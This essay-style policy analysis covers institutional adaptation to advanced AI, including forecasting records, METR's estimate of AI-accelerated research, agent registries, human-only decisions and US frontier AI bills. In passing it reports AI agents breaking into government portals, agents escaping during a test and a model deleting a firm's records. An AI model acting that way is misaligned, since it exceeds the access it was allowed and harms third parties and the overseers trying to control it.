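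Some of the essay's predictions can already be tested, including Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of what happens is unpredictable and people are already near the limit of accuracy. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, saying that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. A tie would be expected if both sides had reached the limit, so the prediction has held so far, but a clear lead for the bots next year would refute it.

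They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In 2026 an AI out-argued champion debaters, but that experiment doesn't settle whether the prediction is right, because the AI was changing opinions on policy and participants gave up nothing by changing their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption but still see a need for reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Bommasani wrote that human and organisational change would still set the pace, but that institutions need "serious reforms to keep serving their purpose".

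### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but AI researchers could multiply much faster because a company can run more copies of a model whenever it has more chips or finds a more efficient way to run it. In their summary, they say that once AI "meaningfully substitutes for human researchers", a century's progress in a decade is likely even if AI never improves itself and companies soon stop adding computing power.

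*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the term "grand challenges" for developments that force important and hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Examples include new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI. Courts and legislatures would have to deal with these at roughly their present speed. The audit trail for American stock orders took ten years to go from proposal to first data. At ten times the usual pace of invention, a century's worth of new technology would have arrived in those ten years.

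The argument depends heavily on AI replacing human researchers, and new evidence on how close that is appeared in 2026. Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

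Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check it properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could still see one large jump and otherwise steady progress.

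A doubling in the pace of progress would imply a much bigger change in how Anthropic's researchers work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms had each supplied half of progress, and computing power kept growing at the old rate. Algorithms would then have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because a half plus one and a half makes two.

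Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives computing power and labour equal weight, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough guess to ten times. If faster progress keeps causing further speed-ups, Cotra says, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

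That extrapolation requires AI to take over work it can't yet do. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic did see "signs of life". In August, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research" reached a conclusion similar to METR's from two case studies.

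MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress would also have to include fields far from software, such as medicine and energy, where researchers must run trials on patients or build a plant to see whether it works. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the social cost of such experiments to limit the speed of discovery, however clever the researcher. METR's estimate makes rapid progress in AI itself more plausible than it was in 2025, but it doesn't show that drug trials will finish sooner.

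Forecasters' recent mistakes suggest the same gap between what AI can do and what it has changed. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd, who scored 18 months of forecasts, reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd's own guess was that AI would reach 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

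The forecasters also underestimated adoption, but by much less. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion by July, which is less than 0.1% of the world's output. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

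### When institutions stop needing people's work

Both of those views assume that adapting to AI is good if it happens in time. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about the outcome of adapting. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's contributions. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers, so people who are treated badly can do some damage by withholding their effort. If AI does the work, people lose that influence even if nobody seizes power. They think this could happen without any single breakthrough, through the incentives that companies and governments already have.

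Suppose a council uses an AI agent to answer complaints written by residents' agents. The backlog disappears, and every acknowledgement goes out within three working days. By the usual measures, the procedure has adapted very well. But no official has had to listen to a resident, and if the council gets its money from taxes on AI companies, it has less reason to care whether residents are satisfied.

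This view relies on adoption, mainly of AI that replaces workers, and treats legal change as potentially harmful. The history of accident law gives it some support. Strong unions did more than dangerous industries to bring about workers' compensation laws in the American states, and workers would have had much less bargaining power if employers could have replaced them with software.

The least certain part of the argument is how much of people's influence comes from their work. Pensioners don't work, but politicians take great care not to offend them, because they vote. The argument holds only if elections also weaken, or at least if governments find voters easier to ignore once they no longer depend on voters for money. That has some precedent in countries that live on oil revenue, but most were not well-established democracies when the oil money came.

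*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. METR's findings make that assumption easier to accept for the next year or two, but not for the decades that a slow loss of influence might take. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) questions the endpoint, arguing that even artificial general intelligence would not make a truly "post-human bureaucracy" possible. The job figures from 2026 can't settle these disagreements, because any effect of AI on employment is still too small to have changed anyone's bargaining power much.

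### Erosion from inside

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that current AI systems erode expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people from one another. They call these systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they think the design of AI is incompatible with how these institutions work, so the harm doesn't depend on misuse.

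A judge who has to read a whole file to write an opinion may notice that a precedent fits the case badly. A judge who edits an AI draft has less reason to look for such problems, and a clerk who never writes drafts may not learn to recognize them. On this account, the important factor is how fast institutions adopt AI for their own decisions. A flood of mail speeds up adoption because some offices respond to it with AI tools, and an office could damage its own judgement while trying to keep up.

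The harm, though, probably comes from how an institution uses the technology, not from the technology itself. The AI assistant used on Los Angeles default judgments helped reviewers catch errors by sending them back to the evidence. A tool that wrote the judgment for them might well have had the effect Hartzog and Silbey fear. This difference is a reason to restrict some uses and encourage others.

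Marcus admires the paper, but in *How Generative AI is destroying society* he wanted the word "Generative" in the paper's title, because the critique concerns current approaches and not all possible AI. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that public trust in institutions had already been falling for years. Anyone who wants to blame AI for a further fall will have to separate its effect from the earlier decline. So far, nobody has measured expertise inside an institution before and after it adopted AI.

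### Countries adapting at different speeds

All four views are mostly about AI and society in general, but countries make their own laws. Mississippi adopted workers' compensation 64 years after Germany did. There is no reason to expect the present transition to end everywhere at once.

Countries also begin from different positions, and a country may be well prepared in some institutions but not in others. The US government relies more on taxing employment than Britain's does, so a fall in wages would hurt the American budget sooner. Denmark already pays unemployment benefits to some graduates who have never worked, but Germany's social courts have little protection against a flood of cases.

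Uneven progress can help those that act later. New York modelled its 1910 compensation act on the British one, and the SEC could copy a safeguard that futures exchanges already used. But as of April 2026 no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, so the first government to adopt one would have no model to copy.

A country has a harder time adapting alone when the agents come from abroad. OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian government portal, and Australia learned of it only when an American company sent an email. Australian law can apply to conduct overseas, but most of the evidence is on the company's servers. Even if Australia passes its planned AI safety law in 2027, it could still depend on how other countries supervise the companies that train the models.

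Competition could also push countries to match the least careful among them. A government that required people to make certain decisions might lose business to one that let software make them more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues include international coordination among the things needed to preserve human influence. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried, because sector-specific regulation has stopped companies in many industries from cutting corners on safety. Their examples, such as meatpacking and mining in the United States, mostly involve businesses that had to operate where the regulator could inspect them, whereas an AI company can serve a country without having an office there.

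## Proposals for managing the transition

Proposals for managing the transition differ greatly in how many people would have to agree before anything changed. A hospital can rewrite its complaints procedure on its own, whereas slowing AI development everywhere would require agreement between countries.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

The policy researcher Helen Toner proposed the idea of an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer is the time between the first AI system that can do something dangerous and the point when almost anyone can run one. The first such system is very expensive to train, but the cost of matching it falls fast. Often within a couple of years, a laptop's gaming chip can do what once took a world-class computing cluster. Toner concludes that governments can't permanently keep a particular ability out of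 the wrong hands, and that trying would take ever more intrusive surveillance. But during the buffer they know what is coming and can prepare.

Toner was concerned with hackers and terrorists. Her examples include helping power companies rework their security, putting new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. She suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the open release of the newest models and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems people build gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

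The idea needs some adjustment for courts and public offices. Companies sell their best chatbots to the public soon after finishing them, so the German social courts had almost no buffer in Toner's sense. They were protected because people took time to change their habits. In the US federal courts, the self-represented share of cases rose sharply only in fiscal 2024, which began ten months after ChatGPT's release. Offices may now have a similar interval before people widely use agents that fill in forms on their own. The study of 84 flooding cases found little sign of such agents.

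An office could use the transition period to audit its procedures. Staff would list everything that outsiders can submit, note what currently stops people from submitting more, and work out when the procedure would fail. Suppose a complaints team of eight officers, each with 150 hours a month for the work, handles 400 complaints a month at three hours each. This takes all 1,200 of their hours. If the number of complaints and the time each one takes both rise by a quarter, the work rises to 1,875 hours a month, and the backlog grows by 675 hours every month. The team could also run an agent on a copy of its own website to see how much of the process it can complete.

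Officials rarely spend money on a problem that hasn't arrived. Legislators, for example, acted on factory accidents only after employers' costs had climbed. But an audit costs little and needs no new law. Drafting a better form or a change to the regulations takes months, so an early audit gives an office an alternative to a hurried fee when the surge comes. Any head of service could start one tomorrow, and a national audit office could push slower services to do the same.

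Toner admits that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if a new technique suddenly and greatly improves models that people already have. She is also much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

### Registration, records and disputes

Hadfield and Koh start by observing that people designed market institutions for other people. Even personal identity is partly a legal invention. The Qin state in ancient China imposed surnames so that it could tax people, and in Athens only registered citizens could own land or enforce a contract in court. A company today has to register before it can sue or be sued, but AI agents make purchases without any equivalent registration.

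One proposal is to require every agent that enters into a contract to be registered to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. An agent ID could include the registration. Hadfield and Koh see a legal difficulty with this because courts seldom hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. Agency law also limits a principal's liability to acts within the authority the principal gave or appeared to give. If someone tells an agent to make a million dollars, it is hard to say which acts fall outside its authority. Hadfield and Koh expect that legislators will need new liability rules, but they leave open what those should be.

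Some proposals also address what records to keep of an agent's conduct. Before modern regulation, European merchants could trade with strangers partly because private organisations kept track of who had cheated. In the same way, a shop might look up whether an agent had honoured its earlier orders. But a permanent blacklist would be harsh on an agent that broke one contract by accident. Long records can also send too much business to the few agents that already have good ones. An owner can retire an agent with a bad record and start a fresh copy, so the record would have to follow the owner to be much use.

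Hadfield and Koh call for digital institutions that can adjudicate disputes over agents' transactions, but they don't design one. A modest version might work like the disputes process for bank cards. The payment company would hold the money while a program compared the order with the buyer's permission, and either side could appeal to a person. This would settle many cases where an agent overspent, but not Maria's, because her permission never mentioned a shoe size. Hadfield and Koh also suggest something like occupational licences for agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure. Payment companies and large marketplaces could introduce records and dispute services without waiting for legislators, though only a legislature could make registration compulsory.

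### One payment under the Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) sets out a much more detailed design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Existing technical standards can confirm that an agent may use a computer system, but they can't establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person validly gave it authority. Under AULA, an independent registry would tie every agent to an identified person or company. The registrar would know the name, but the public entry would not show it. The agent's instructions and contracts would each be written as ordinary legal text, accompanied where possible by clauses that a program can run. A program outside the AI model, called a legal interlock, would check each legally significant act against those clauses before the agent carried it out.

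The paper's main example is a payment between two banks. Suppose a company asks Bank A to pay a supplier $40,000 through Bank B, and Bank A lets its payments agent send up to $50,000 at a time. The company's instruction reaches the interlock in a signed package that also contains the agent's permissions. The interlock confirms that this is the registered agent, then checks the payment against Bank A's limit, the company's instruction and the contract governing dealings between the two banks' agents. All of them permit it, so the verdict is "allow" and the agent pays. Bank B's agent runs its own interlock with the same version of the shared clauses. Each bank records the verdict, the time, the clauses applied and a digital fingerprint of the payment, while the payment details stay between the banks.

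If the company asked for $60,000, the interlock would forward the question to the system that holds the agent's current legal status before any money moved. If the agent tried to pay a supplier the company hadn't named, the interlock would deny the payment. When the clauses can't settle a question, such as whether the goods were of satisfactory quality, the interlock sends it to a named person, whose answer goes into the record. The company can cancel its instruction, which ends the agent's authority to pay. An agent that passes the job to a helper can't give the helper more authority than it has.

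Nobody has tested the whole AULA design. The detailed specification of how an agent would present its authority to a stranger is still to come. Blycha and colleagues have an interest in AULA's adoption, since they invite governments and companies to hold commercial discussions with them.

A registry's largest weakness, which agent IDs share, is that it does nothing about agents whose owners don't register them. Blycha and colleagues accept that the benefits depend on how many participants register, and they want organisations to admit only registered agents. Banks are the most likely to do this first because they already check their customers' identities. Singapore's government is exploring whether it could adapt the internet's domain name system to track agents and whether it needs a national registry.

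### Democratic control over coded rules

If a program decides whether an act is lawful before it happens, whoever wrote its rules has in effect written some of the law, though voters didn't choose that person. Courts may never see a mistake in those rules, because an act that the program blocks often leaves no dispute to bring before them. For example, someone coding the English complaints regulations would have to define what it means for a decision to "affect" a patient. At present an official decides that in each case, and a court can correct the official.

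In the system Blycha and colleagues propose, legislators would still pass each law and judges would still interpret it. The ordinary text would remain in force, and only rules clear enough to code would have a coded clause. Anything else would go to a person or to a separate program that evaluates the text. A component that learns from earlier decisions could make a verdict stricter but could never turn a refusal into permission. They also want registry operators to have a legal duty to be accurate and impartial.

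This is a good answer for spending limits and tax thresholds. New Zealand began experimenting with coded rules in 2018, France's finance ministry has coded parts of its tax law, and the state of New South Wales coded a regulation on community gaming in 2020. Most such work is still at the pilot stage and covers simple rules like these. The answer is weaker for the program that evaluates uncoded text. Even if it errs only toward refusal, it can deny people benefits they are legally entitled to. A legislature that adopts such a system should publish the coded clauses, debate them as it debates statutes, and give people a quick appeal to an official who can overrule the program.

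In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, with checks and balances among all four. They stress that this would not make the systems legal persons. The proposal usefully draws attention to how much power a widely used system can have, but it risks obscuring that a company controls the system and can change it.

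### Decisions that only a person may make

Some proposals would instead keep agents out of particular decisions. In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the HALO Act, which covers the American military's use of AI in lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance. The bill would write safety requirements into law, including a clear chain of command, according to his office's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026).

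Outside the military, there is no agreed list of decisions to reserve for people. There is a strong case for reserving decisions where a mistake would do grave and irreversible harm, such as whether to impose a long prison sentence or take a child from its parents. The case is also strong for decisions that have value only because people make them, such as votes and jury verdicts. Decisions to pay a routine benefit meet neither condition, as long as the claimant can appeal to a person. Reserving jobs to protect wages is a separate question, and changes to taxes and unemployment insurance can protect wages without making a service slower.

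The law already reserves more decisions for people than most of us realise. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that the standards for delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions in court remain tied to human officials. This can cause problems, as it did in the 2018 Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. A taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel the interest on his debt if he paid about A$839,000, which he did. The tax office later said that the letter was a mistake. Two of the three judges ruled for the tax office, holding that there had been no decision to cancel the interest because no official had gone through the mental process of making one.

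Requiring a signature isn't enough to enforce a rule that people must review automated decisions. An official who has to review 400 automated recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will soon approve nearly all of them. A stronger law would cap each reviewer's caseload, require written reasons, and void any decision that lacks them. Inspectors could also plant cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports do by adding images of weapons to baggage X-rays.

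The main argument against reserving decisions for people is that people are often slow and inconsistent, and AI may come to make fewer mistakes. Where that happens, some people will get a wrong result that AI would have avoided. Accepting those errors is still reasonable for prison sentences, because a prisoner is entitled to reasons from someone who can be questioned about them, but it would be hard to justify for parking permits. Most of the proposals on this list would need legislators to act first, but courts can set rules for their own judges, as the American federal courts have done with AI-drafted opinions.

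### Public bodies with agents of their own

Public bodies can also use AI to handle the machine-written letters they receive, and some already do, but the law limits this. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, unless a contract, a statute or their own explicit consent provides for it. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied this rule to Schufa, a German credit agency, and held that producing a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A public body therefore can't always avoid the rule by having a person approve the AI's output.

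Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the official would have had no discretion. This is a sensible division because full automation suits a tax calculation but not a choice about which of two applicants needs a council flat more urgently. Judges in the overloaded social courts could ask an agent to index a 4,000-page letter, but the German constitution leaves the judgment to them.

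Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Blycha and colleagues cite, did not use advanced AI. From 2015 the government compared welfare payments with annual tax records, assuming that each person earned their income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and correctly claimed benefits in the second would be treated as earning A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, and so would seem to have been working while claiming. An AI agent following the same rule would have made the same error faster. Officials had removed most of the human checks that might have caught such errors, and people had to disprove the debts themselves. The government conceded in 2019 that it had no legal basis for raising debts this way.

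There is some evidence that fixed checks make AI more dependable for public advice. Blycha and colleagues describe tests at Flinders University of software that limits a model to approved sources, requires citations and passes risky questions to a person. The software improved all four models tested, over about 12,600 scored answers in two Australian states. The researchers limited their recommendations to single questions and answers, so the tests are little help in deciding whether an agent should handle a whole claim.

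Hartzog and Silbey's worry that officials will lose their own judgement applies here. Residents' agents might also write to a council's agents without anyone reading the messages. The best way to address these concerns is to choose the task carefully. A council could start with tools that find the relevant page for an official, like the assistant tested on default judgments in Los Angeles, and keep a phone line answered by a person. It needs money and staff training more than a new law.

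### Three bills in Congress

Most of the proposals so far take the speed of AI development as given. Three bills in the United States, none of which is law, would let the government influence that speed, at least for the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

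| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release of a model | Government can block it | Developer needs approval first | Government can block it |
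| Status | Revised bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive proposal and sets no binding federal safety standards, while the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards. Placing evaluators inside companies addresses a problem that Hadfield and Koh raised in 2025, which is that a regulator can buy a car and crash it but can't afford to rebuild a leading AI model to find out how the company trained it.

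In the 2026 break-ins, the model that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have covered it. The SAFE AI Act would come closer because it would also require testing before a company uses a model internally. But the Hugging Face agents escaped during a test, so the evaluators would have had to check the test environment as well as the model.

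The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under the Act, the firm whose records one of Anthropic's models deleted would have a much simpler claim. The final text should still be more lenient when companies report such actions promptly, so that they keep searching their logs. Meanwhile, prosecutors are trying to use existing law. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

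Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of AI development. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to make companies set and keep "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing their models. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capabilities would be hard to enforce because there is no agreed way to measure them, as the wide range of METR's estimates for Anthropic showed. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be cruder but easier to check.

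The proposal's weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If AI keeps improving at twice its earlier speed, companies will make as much progress in those 18 months as used to take three years.

### Objections to slowing down, and who goes first

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that extraordinary interventions impose heavy burdens and that governments should need a strong justification for them. It compares AI with nuclear weapons. Stopping the spread of those weapons took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and worked as well as it did only because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck once a capability has become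 cheap.

Toner's reasoning is a partial reply. Training the most advanced model still takes hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so a regulator would have only a handful of companies to watch. Rules aimed at those companies can delay a new capability even if they can't contain it afterwards. Slowing down would therefore lengthen the adaptation buffer, but the delay would be largely wasted if institutions didn't use the time. It also wouldn't help a court whose extra cases come from chatbots that people already have.

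Congress has made limited progress in the past year. The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models, the Foundation for American Innovation notes. Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to senators asking for mandatory standards and independent audits without any loss of state powers (ARI, 2026). Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill, has not formally joined it.

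Eleven AI bills had left committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control, and the bills will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

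The companies' position is mixed. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

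States acted first, and California, New York and Illinois have laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most advanced models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The White House has also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Neither the states nor the White House can limit how fast companies in other countries develop AI. If the United States slowed its own companies and China did not, American firms would bear the cost and the capabilities would still arrive, perhaps a little later. A limit on pace would therefore require the two governments to act more or less together.
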